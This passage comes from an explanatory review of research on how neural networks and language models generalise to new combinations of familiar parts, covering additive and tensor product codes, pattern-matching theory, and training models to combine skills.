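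f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term lets the model memorise any training set. For an unseen pair, training never gave that term a value, so only f₁(a) + f₂(b) remains. The model can therefore generalise only on tasks where a sum gives the right answer.

| Task | Can a sum solve it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the hidden values of two symbols | Yes | The answer is a sum |
| Given A > B and B > C, decide whether A > C | Yes | Each item gets a score, and the model subtracts one from the other |
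| Respond to one of two features, depending on a context | Yes, if training paired each context with each feature | The model learns a value for each pairing of context and feature |
| Given A = B and B = C, decide whether A = C | No | Whether two items match depends on both together |

To see why the last task is impossible, suppose that A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and that training included none of the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC. The model should give a positive score to the matching pairs, AC and DF, and a negative score to AF and DC. But the scores for AC and DF have the same sum as the scores for AF and DC, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and that sum can't be both positive and negative.

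Even when a sum would work, the model may not find the right one. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one such problem a memorisation leak. In the addition task, the model gives part of the credit for each training answer to the specific pair and not to its two symbols. On unseen pairs that part is missing, so the answer is too small by a factor of

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the code devoted to each single symbol and p is the number of symbols that training pairs with every other symbol. If S is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the pair, and training covers only the pairs that include a zero, then p is 1 and the factor is two-thirds. A pair whose values add up to 6 gets the answer 4. With p = 3 the answer is about 5.1. The error disappears only if the code contains nothing about specific pairs, and such a code could not solve the context task at all.

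The other problem is a shortcut bias. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicted the answer for two-thirds of the training examples. Some models relied on the context, memorised the exceptions and got every unseen combination wrong, while others whose representations had a slightly different balance between parts and pairs got them all right.

When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ordinary image networks on pictures of digits and everyday objects, the networks showed both problems: their sums were too small, and they did worse than chance on the hardest context task. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and the limits they describe apply only to learners whose representation stays fixed. A deep network can reshape its representation during training or combine the parts in later layers. Representing the parts separately makes them available, but adding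 their contributions is not enough for a request like explaining a tax rule in rhyme, so something else in the network has to make the parts work together.

### Keeping track of which part goes where

A plain sum also loses word order. Adding the word vectors gives the same result for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", the sentences that Fodor and Pylyshyn used to define systematicity.

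The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1987 called the tensor product representation. It treats a sentence as a set of fillers, such as John, each paired with a role, such as subject. Each filler and each role has a vector, and multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table for the pair. The sum of these tables represents the whole sentence.

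Let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the tables are:

| Sentence | Subject's table | Object's table | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John loves the girl | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The two sums differ, and a simple operation recovers who is in which role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls this unbinding. Half the sum of the two numbers in each bracket gives the subject. For the first sentence, the results are 1 and 2, which is John. Half the difference gives the object, here 3 and 1, which is the girl.

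This code is still a sum of parts, but the parts are now pairs of fillers and roles. The vector for John as object can be computed from the vectors for John and for the object role, even if John has only ever been a subject. A network could instead have an unrelated vector for every pairing, one for John as subject and another for John as object. It would distinguish the two sentences just as well, but it could not work out the vector for a new pairing.

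### Symbolic structure in language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for tensor product codes in networks not designed to use them. In their method, DISCOVER, they first guess which fillers and roles an input contains. They then fit vectors for those fillers and roles so that the tensor product formula, followed by one fixed linear transformation, comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

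The first experiments used small networks that reversed lists of letters. The substitute vectors produced the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time when each letter's role gave its position from both ends of the list. They did badly when all letters had the same role, as in a plain sum, which shows that the method can fail.

The researchers studied the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. The formula captured these vectors well, but the test used a separate decoder trained to reconstruct the text, so it did not show that the language models themselves used the code.

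To address that problem, the main experiment tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer and kept only those for the fixed wording of the prompt. With roles tailored to each task, the model's accuracy changed by at most 2.36 percentage points.

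They also edited single parts. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector that the formula gives for a 3 in that position and added the vector for an 8. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and such edits worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, or a letter from one list to another. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model uses the code to produce its answers, at least on short, regular tasks where the researchers could specify the roles in advance.

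The researchers also fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third position. It still predicted the network's vectors for those pairings far better than it could have if the vectors were unrelated, though there were exceptions, including arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This rules out a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing. It isn't evidence of compositional generalisation, because the network had trained on the withheld pairings as usual, so we can't infer from this what it would do with a pairing that was new to it.

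McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point out that many networks generalise badly to new combinations. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop a regular code only for the pairings in its training data. They give the example of word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. In its vectors, king − man + woman is close to queen. But word2vec looks up each word in a table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, its entry would be meaningless, however regular the rest of the table was.

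The codes are also only approximate. The decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of complicated sentences exactly from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96 per cent from the formula's cleaner versions of those vectors. The decoder had trained only on the real vectors, so it had presumably learned to rely on a structure that they contain in noisy form. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports similar structure in a network trained on the board game Othello, where the vectors for the board's state break down into vectors for squares and vectors for colours.

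### Predicting which combinations fail

If parts have their own directions, combinations should fail more often when those directions are close together. A network has to store far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.8 (0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they coincide). Measuring one feature along its direction then also picks up 80 per cent of the other. Without noise, a network could correct for this exactly, but the correction magnifies any noise by a factor of 1.7, or about 7 if the cosine is 0.99.

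*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to predict the failures of language models. One test used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers kept only questions where the model could answer both steps separately. They measured the angle between the model's vectors for the two steps and predicted that the model would fail on the questions with the smallest angles. They could make this prediction without asking the model the full question.

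They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a ranking puts the failures first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the model's failure rate.

| Model | Score on two-step questions | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |

A second test covered factual recall in ten languages other than English and treated each question as a combination of a fact and a language. The ranking beat chance in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B, and in 19 of 20 cases for two other models. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B in Chinese. The researchers suggest that this model learned some facts directly in Chinese, so it did not need to combine the fact and the language.

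The predictions are consistently better than chance but not very accurate. For individual two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between closeness and success was −0.21, so the angle accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. The method also depends on first subtracting the average vector for each type of question. This subtraction is reasonable, because questions of the same type have similar vectors for reasons unrelated to the particular facts, but the result is a little fragile because the correlation had the opposite sign without it.

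Angles might also reflect something else that makes a combination hard, such as how rarely its parts occur together in training. Lu and colleagues could check this only in small transformers trained on SCAN, where they knew the full training data. The angles predicted failure better than word frequency or co-occurrence in 11 of 13 settings. Lu and colleagues also trained 75 networks on identical data with different random starting points. For each network, they ranked the angles from all 75 from worst to best at predicting that network's failures. If the angles mattered only because of the data, a network's own angles should have ranked 38th on average, but they ranked 42nd.

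The effect is small, but it suggests that the geometry of a particular network is related to which combinations it gets wrong. To show that the geometry causes these errors, researchers would have to move two directions further apart inside a trained model and check whether a combination that used to fail now works.

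## The view that models match patterns near what they have seen

A network that represents the parts of a problem only approximately may do well on a new combination mainly because that combination resembles ones it has seen. On this sceptical view, a model handles an unfamiliar problem by matching pieces of it to pieces of problems it has seen solved, and it fails when it finds no suitable match. The best-known early evidence came from arithmetic and puzzles, though later models do far better, at least on arithmetic. A more precise version of the view defines which combinations a pattern matcher can handle and how much data it needs, and small transformers trained on artificial tasks behave roughly as it predicts. It is much less clear that language models have the same limits, because those tasks leave a model almost nothing to learn except matches.

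### Multiplication as a test case

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested OpenAI's models on three tasks that mostly require careful step-by-step work: multiplying long numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

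The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on solutions with every step written out gave the same result. Training for sixty passes through the data, far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, cost $50,000 and did not help.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of solved problems. They drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results and counted how often the whole calculation behind each result had appeared in training. These calculations had appeared considerably more often when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. That fits the matching view, but common calculations, such as those with many zeros, may also be easy. The researchers could not look inside the models to check.

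When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers came with an error in the working, so the written steps probably did not produce those answers. The paper suggests that the model had seen many of these products in pretraining. But there are 810,000 of them, and the model may have computed them in some other way.

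Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors must build up over a long calculation. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c at each later step. After many steps, the success rate is at most about c/(c + ε). If ε is 1 per cent, this limit is 9 per cent when c is 0.1 per cent and 80 per cent when c is 4 per cent. The limit can therefore be much higher for a model that goes back and corrects its mistakes, even slowly, than for one that recovers only by luck.

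Later work suggests that transformers struggle with multiplication because of how they learn it, not because they are unable to represent it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with only two layers to multiply four-digit numbers. Trained on questions and answers alone, it got less than 1 per cent right. It learned the digits near both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. Dziri and colleagues had predicted this kind of partial success, because the outer digits of a product depend mainly on the outer digits of the numbers being multiplied.

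The same network got every product right when its training examples first showed all the working, then a little less at each stage until they showed none. Bai and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier positions) that each picked out a pair of digits to multiply. The network stored the products of these pairs and retrieved them later to compute the digits of the answer. This looks more like long multiplication than a search for similar problems, though the result covers only four-digit numbers.

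Current language models also score much higher. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right in an informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, including one with nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that one in an earlier run, *are llms any good at mental math*. This is weak evidence against pattern matching, because the numbers were 987,654,321 and 123,456,789, and the product of such a neat pair may well appear in the training text.

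*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measured how far a model gets before its first mistake. GPT-5.2's limit for multiplication was 126, so the model was not fully reliable with three-digit numbers. But a single mistake sets this limit, so the model could still have a high average score.

### Interchangeable fragments

"Pattern matching" is a slippery diagnosis, because a critic can attribute almost any success to some resemblance to the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give the term a definition that allows predictions in advance. Their basic task has two steps:

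answer = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

The function f1 turns x1 and x2 into an intermediate result, and f2 combines that result with x3. The learner sees only the three inputs and the answer. For example, x1 could be "author of", x2 a book title and x3 a question about a person. The intermediate result is then the author, whose name the learner never sees. Suppose that training contains these examples:

| x1 and x2 | x3 | Answer |
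| --- | --- | --- |
| Author of *1984* | Year of birth | 1903 |
| Author of *Animal Farm* | Year of birth | 1903 |
| Author of *1984* | City of death | London |

"Author of *1984*" and "author of *Animal Farm*" give the same answer in the same context, which is evidence that they are interchangeable. Swapping one for the other in the bottom row produces a new and correct statement, that the author of *Animal Farm* died in London. The learner can reach it without knowing that George Orwell wrote both books.

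But one shared context can be misleading. Evelyn Waugh, who wrote *Brideshead Revisited*, was also born in 1903 but died in Somerset. A second shared context, such as the year of death, would have distinguished the two writers. The definition therefore includes the number of shared contexts, or witnesses, written as w here and as k by Chang and colleagues. Two fragments are interchangeable at level w if both appear in at least w of the same contexts in the training data, and if the answer is the same for both in every context they share.

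The coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from the training examples by such swaps. Swaps can be chained, so if A is interchangeable with B, and B with C, the learner can use an example about A to answer a question about C, even if A and C never shared a context. In this account, pattern matching means generalisation within the coverage. A computer can work out the coverage from the data alone, before training.

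### Accuracy rises with the number of witnesses

To test the theory, Chang and colleagues built tasks with 50 symbols in which f1 and f2 were random lookup tables, each mapping every pair of symbols to a symbol. They kept 30 per cent of the entries in each table out of training, which left about 61,000 combinations of familiar steps. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on some of these combinations and tested them on others.

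With 10,000 training examples, accuracy on unseen combinations rose strongly with w. The models quickly learned combinations with many witnesses but improved slowly on those with few, even over 50,000 passes through the data. One witness was rarely enough in practice. With 5,000 training examples, every test combination was already inside the coverage at w = 1, but the models needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of them right within a reasonable training time.

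This is good evidence for the theory, because all of these combinations used steps that occurred in training. If performance depended only on whether the steps had occurred in training, all of the combinations would have the same score.

Accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2 per cent on combinations that required a missing table entry. This was inevitable, because nobody can deduce a missing entry in a random table from the others. The result confirms that the experiment left no other way to find the answer, but it shows little about what transformers do when another way exists.

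The models also developed something like an intermediate result. Pairs of inputs that led to the same intermediate symbol had similar internal vectors. Chang and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between two such vectors was higher than between other vectors, by an average of 0.28 for combinations with one or two witnesses, 0.43 for those with three and 0.50 for those with more. Replacing one of these vectors with the vector for a different intermediate symbol tended to change the answer to the one that symbol would give. So matching in this sense does not rule out separate representations of the parts, and may be one way a network learns them.

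### How much data matching needs

With v symbols, there are v² possible pairs of x1 and x2, and v³ possible inputs. Chang and colleagues prove that a pattern matcher that requires w witnesses can cover every combination of familiar steps with about

v^(2.5 − 0.5/w)

training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for w = 1 and 2.25 for w = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as w grows.

The formula comes from a rough calculation. If training contains N random examples, each possible input appears with probability of about p = N/v³. Two pairs both appear in a given context with probability p², so they share about vp² contexts on average. When that number is small, the chance that they share at least w contexts is roughly (vp²)^w. About v pairs lead to each intermediate result, so training links each pair to about v(vp²)^w others. This number must be at least about one, because a pair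 with no links is isolated from the rest. Setting it equal to one gives p = v^(−0.5 − 0.5/w), and multiplying by v³ gives the formula.

For w of 2 or more, they also prove that noticeably fewer examples are not enough for tasks where any two different intermediate results give the same answer in fewer than w contexts. Random tables do not meet this condition for w = 2, because two intermediate results give the same answer in one context on average, and many pairs do so in two or more.

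In the experiments with 50 to 200 symbols, the number of examples the models needed grew with an exponent of 2.26, which corresponds to a w of about 2. This is a fairly weak test of the theory, because the theory allows any exponent from 2 to 2.5 and does not specify how many witnesses a transformer should need.

The exponent was 2.43 for a task in which two steps run side by side before a third combines their results, and 2.58 for a chain of three steps. The theorem covers neither task. The researchers also compared models of different sizes and obtained the following exponents, which differ slightly from the main figures for the two longer tasks.

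| Task | 68 million parameters | 96 million | 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Two side by side, then one to combine them | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.17 |
| Three in a chain | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

The exponents for two and three steps barely depend on model size. The exponent for the side-by-side task varies more, but this may only reflect measurement error. The researchers located each required number of examples only to within 25 per cent, which could shift an exponent by about 0.2 over a fourfold range of symbols. If bigger models do not need less data, then making language models larger without training them on more varied text would do little for combinations that depend on matching.

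Pattern matching still takes far fewer examples than memorisation. A learner that only stored its examples would need to see every combination, so the number it needed would grow like v³. A pattern matcher needs a smaller share of the combinations as v grows. The top row of the table below comes from the experiment, and the other rows extrapolate from it, assuming that the number of examples needed grows like v^2.26.

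| Symbols | Possible combinations of familiar steps | Examples needed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 61,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| 200 | 3.9 million | 460,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 490 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.6% |

These numbers are still much larger than the D ln D of the theorem about shared steps, but pattern matching accounts for only part of them. The table for f1 has v² unrelated entries, so no learner can know anything about a pair of inputs it has never seen. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore need about v² examples. As the number of symbols rises from 50 to 10,000, that minimum grows 40,000-fold and the pattern matcher's requirement grows about 160,000-fold.

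### When one input matters twice

Pattern matching becomes harder when one input affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the question is how old the author was when the book came out. The title is now needed to identify both the author and the publication date. Orwell was 45 when *1984* appeared and 42 when *Animal Farm* did, so the two titles are no longer interchangeable, even though they have the same author. A pattern matcher cannot combine what it has learned about Orwell from each book and has to learn about him separately for each one.

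Chang and colleagues created such a task by making x2 an input to f2 as well as f1. With 50 symbols, their transformers failed to master it even when trained on 50,000 examples, most of the possible combinations. Neither a model with 1.5 billion parameters nor Mamba, a different network design, did better. Writing out intermediate steps helped but did not eliminate the problem.

After 36,000 passes through the data, one model did reach 96 per cent. But its internal vectors were similar only for inputs that shared both the intermediate result and x2, so it had in effect learned a separate representation of Orwell for each book. The researchers suggest that this weakness may contribute to language models' difficulties with planning, where the same fact often matters at several points.

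Random tables probably exaggerate the problem. In the ordinary two-step task, 2,500 pairs lead to 50 intermediate results, so each pair is interchangeable with about 49 others. In the two-route task, those others must also share x2, which leaves about one on average, and finding it helps a model little. The table for f2 also grows from 2,500 entries to 125,000. By contrast, the last step in working out the author's age is a subtraction, and a model that can subtract does not need a table.

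### What random tables leave out

Chang and colleagues chose random tables to remove other ways of generalising. They name two that real tasks allow. One is to use a general property of a step. Someone who knows that order does not matter in addition can get from 3 + 5 to 5 + 3 without any shared contexts. The other is to reuse an operation at a different step. A model that has learned who wrote *1984* from questions where this is the first step could use the same fact in questions where it is the last. In the experiments, f1 and f2 were unrelated, so the model could not reuse what it had learned about one for the other.

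Earlier researchers found that a model trained on "B is a parent of A" may fail to infer that A is a child of B. Chang and colleagues point out that a pattern matcher would fail in the same way, because the statement in one direction provides no shared contexts for the other.

Reusing a learned rule can let a network solve problems far longer than those it was trained on. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with 321 parameters to multiply binary numbers of two to six digits. The network repeatedly applies one small rule to every cell of a grid, using only neighbouring cells. It then multiplied every test pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 binary digits, which it could not have done by swapping fragments of six-digit problems.

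However, Wei chose the grid to suit long multiplication and trained the network on single steps of the correct procedure. Transformers with the same grid and training learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on longer numbers. Wei also notes that better training methods had raised transformers' accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent without solving the problem of longer numbers. The early sceptics' results on longer numbers have held up better than their scores for GPT-4.

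The definition of interchangeable fragments is also too strict for much of language, because it requires identical answers. In SCAN, an artificial command language, "jump twice" and "walk twice" call for different actions, so no amount of training could make "jump" and "walk" interchangeable in this sense. Yet after training on only 32 longer commands with "jump", a network got most of the others right, presumably because it had learned that the two words behave alike. Explaining a tax rule in rhyme requires the same kind of generalisation, since a model may have seen many other subjects explained in rhyme, but never the answer it now has to write.

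## The view that combining is itself a skill that must be trained

A SCAN network learned to combine "jump" with other words from a few longer commands. According to a sixth view, a learner can also acquire combining as a general skill. Knowing the parts is not enough, but practice at combining some of them should help the learner to combine others, and to combine more of them at once. Training would then have to include the n skills and enough practice to learn the general one, but not examples of all n^k combinations. In several experiments, practice on combinations produced abilities that practice on single skills did not. How far the benefit extends varies widely, and in large language models the practice may partly bring out an ability already learned in pretraining.

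### Practising on thousands of tiny languages

Lake and Baroni, who created SCAN, proposed an early form of this view in 2023. They trained a network on many small artificial languages, each with its own hidden rules. For each language, the network received a few worked examples and had to interpret new phrases with its parameters fixed. Because the words changed meaning from one language to the next, the network could improve only by getting better at working out rules and applying them, not by memorising the words. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

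*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training, and the resulting network interpreted 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new phrases correctly. But the test languages rarely had a new structure, since 178 of the 200 used three rule types that had also occurred together in training. When the researchers varied the structure themselves, the network did much worse. Its accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on phrases of two symbols to 64.5 per cent on phrases of eight, although training had included both lengths. It could apply each of two rules correctly on its own but failed when one had to follow the other. It also scored zero on rules that simply return one of their inputs, a form that never occurred in training.

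Lake and Baroni had expected the method to work only on languages like those in training. Their network became good at the kinds of combining it was trained on, which is a much narrower skill than the theory requires. A language model starts with far more varied training data, so similar training might teach it more.

### Practice with language skills

Zhao and colleagues gave two language models this kind of practice. They split the 101 skills of *SKILL-MIX* by category, with 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and 48 others, including logic and common sense, for testing. GPT-4 wrote short texts that each showed one, two or three skills, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The 4,077 single-skill texts covered all 101 skills so that the models would know each one. The other 9,880 texts combined two or three skills, using only the 53 training skills.

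The table gives the percentage of tasks on which LLaMA-2-13B-Chat earned full marks when it had to combine held-out skills.

| Extra training | 1 skill | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with one skill | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with one or two | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Texts with one to three | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

The score on three skills rose from 4 to 37 per cent, although none of the practice texts combined any of the tested skills. The gains at four and five skills were smaller, but no practice text had combined that many. The other model, Mistral-7B, went from 8 to 49 per cent on three skills and reached 26 per cent on four.

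Models seem to learn to combine skills better when they train on texts that combine more of them. Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-2 on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, and another on 8,000 texts, of which about 2,000 had three skills. In a test on all 101 skills, the second copy scored 30 per cent on combinations of three skills and 11 per cent on combinations of four, compared with 17 and 1 per cent for the first.

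Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because the practice texts followed its instructions and length limit. A model could learn from them how to fit several skills into a very short text, which has little use outside this test. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the training and test skills are still fairly closely related.

### Testing the multiplication rule

Results from the model trained only on single-skill texts directly test the idea that a model can combine skills once it is reliable at each one. It succeeded 87 per cent of the time with one skill. If skills succeeded or failed independently, it should have succeeded about 76 per cent of the time with two skills and about 66 per cent with three, but it scored 43 and 5 per cent. On the literary and rhetorical skills, it also scored 87 per cent with one skill, but only 15 per cent with two and 0 per cent with three.

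The way the researchers counted successes makes this comparison a little unfair. They took the best of three attempts at each task, which flatters the single-skill score more than the others. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the best of three succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)³. A score of 87 per cent then means that s is only about 0.49. With k skills, each attempt should succeed with probability s^k, so the predicted score is

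1 − (1 − s^k)³

This gives 57 per cent for two skills and 32 per cent for three. The actual scores are still lower, particularly for three.

The length limit is another complication. A text combining k skills may have at most k − 1 sentences, or one sentence if k = 1. Two skills must therefore share a sentence, which would make combining them harder than using either alone for any writer. But scores keep falling beyond two skills, even though the space per skill grows, with two sentences for three skills and three for four. Full marks also require the text to make sense and stay on topic, which probably gets harder with each added skill.

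After practice with up to three skills, the model scored 96 per cent on single skills, which predicts scores of 82 per cent for two skills and 63 per cent for three. Its actual scores were 78 and 37 per cent. Practice at combining therefore nearly closed the gap between the actual and predicted scores for two skills. For three skills, it raised the score from about a sixth of the predicted level to more than half. Improvement in the individual skills cannot explain this, because the prediction already takes it into account.

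### New skills need practice in combinations too

A model that can generally combine skills might still fail to combine one it was trained on only in isolation. *Skill Neologisms* tested this with a small model that had already been trained to combine operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding one to each. The researchers taught it two new operations by adding made-up words to its vocabulary and adjusting only the vectors for those words. They then asked it to pair each new operation with a familiar one that had been missing from the new word's training.

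| Most operations per training example | New operation: mark odd and even digits | New operation: shift digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 46% |
| 2 | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 85% | 72% |

Every row used the same number of training examples. The results varied a lot with the familiar operation, but on average the model combined a new operation more easily when it had learned that operation in combinations. This suggests that training has to include each skill together with some others. That requirement grows roughly in proportion to n, so a large training collection could meet it.

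A little training on combinations of broad skills may greatly improve a model's ability to combine them. When Wei and colleagues added 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill ones, their model's score on complex requests rose from about −23 to 24, on a scale where GPT-4o scored 59. The two sets of examples may also have differed in quality, so training on combinations may not explain the whole increase.

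### Reward for correct answers

The models in these experiments imitated finished examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used reinforcement learning to test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by collapsing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. Then they rewarded it for correct answers on some of the functions, either singly or in nested pairs, and tested it on combinations of the others.

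After practice on single functions, the model got about 90 per cent of single functions right, but under 25 per cent of pairs and almost no chains of three. The multiplication rule predicts 81 per cent for pairs and 73 per cent for chains of three. This is clearer evidence against the rule than the writing test gave, because the model has no sentence limit to meet and each answer is either right or wrong. After practice on pairs, the model solved 64 per cent of new pairs, nearly 30 per cent of chains of three and about 15 per cent of chains of four.

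Before the model practised on pairs of functions, more than half its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for example by considering only one function. After practice that error disappeared, and most failures came from a mistake in a single function. But the first stage of training had consisted entirely of single functions, so the model may have learned to treat every problem as a single function. If so, some of the gain came from unlearning this.

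A further experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Practice on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and practice that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 per cent. Another model that had the same string practice but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. This transfer between different tasks is the best evidence for a general skill of combining, though the improved model still solved only about 6 per cent of four-number puzzles.

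Experiments on ordinary mathematics show a similar pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent but led to little improvement on problems that needed two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on joined problems, where the answer to the first is needed to solve the second. After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 per cent on three-part problems, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78 and 58 per cent.

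The type of training mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model on the same pairs by having it imitate its own correct solutions, it solved only 15 per cent of new pairs and never more than 2.6 per cent of chains of three. Imitation can still help a model learn to combine skills, since LLaMA-2 improved by imitating texts from GPT-4, a much stronger model.

### The arrangement of the steps

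*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* separately tests whether a model can repeat a familiar procedure more times to solve longer problems and whether it can arrange familiar steps in a new way. In the first test, described earlier, models trained on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers partly succeeded with five and six. For the second, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the training data, including four-number versions such as A/B + C + D.

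The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could produce them but rarely did on puzzles where they gave the right answer. So reinforcement learning taught it at least when to use them.

Every four-number puzzle takes three operations, but some arrangements were much harder than others. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models answered correctly when the final operation was a division.

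| Form of the answer | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two numbers divided by two, as in (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers divided by one, as in (A × B − C)/D | 77% | 83% |
| One number divided by three, as in A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

In the last form, the model has to write "A /" before it writes the complicated denominator. The researchers call this a lookahead bottleneck, because the model has to commit to a plan before writing its hardest part. Practice at combining therefore does not make a model equally good at every combination of k steps.

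### When there is no success to reward

The string experiment seems to conflict with *Select and Improve*, where reinforcement learning could not teach a model to chain problems without chained examples in earlier training. The models' starting success rates may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a reward, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts. In *Select and Improve*, the rewarded problems had three to five parts, and a model with no experience of chains probably solved hardly any.

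With eight attempts at each problem, as in *Select and Improve*, a model that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts will solve 57 per cent of problems at least once, while one that succeeds on 0.1 per cent will solve fewer than 1 per cent. A difference in starting success rate would therefore reconcile the two results, but neither study tested this by varying the rate.

Ma and Anand (2026) report an extreme case in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They showed Qwen3-8B three examples of how a grid of numbers changes and asked it to write a program that makes the same change, using a language of 119 operations. The model could not do this at first. After it had trained on 450 single-operation examples, none of its 256,000 attempts at two-operation tasks was correct, and reinforcement learning barely helped. Adding 250 worked examples with two operations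 raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of 64 attempts from 0 to 33.6 per cent.

The examples helped only when they required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. The model solved 18.3 per cent of tasks with 100 examples that had no such shortcut, but under 1 per cent with 100 examples that had one. It solved 6.9 per cent when the programs needed two operations but the grids shown could also fit a simpler program. Many texts or problems that appear to combine skills may likewise be useless as practice because they require only one.

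This model also did poorly on longer programs. After training on 250 two-operation examples, it succeeded only 2.2 per cent of the time with three operations. Ma and Anand suggest that models in other studies had already learned much of the ability to combine during pretraining, whereas this language was new to their model. The instructions in the string and writing tests also name the functions or skills to use. Here the model has to find the operations itself, and 119 operations can form up to about 14,000 ordered pairs, so some of its failures may come from failing to find the right operations.

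### Creating an ability or bringing it out

Before Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 to combine skills, the model had already been trained on about two trillion tokens of text, including many examples of skills being combined. The additional training may have created a general ability to combine skills, or it may have made an existing ability easier to bring out. If it only did the latter, it explains the higher test scores but not where the ability came from, which one of the other theories would have to explain.

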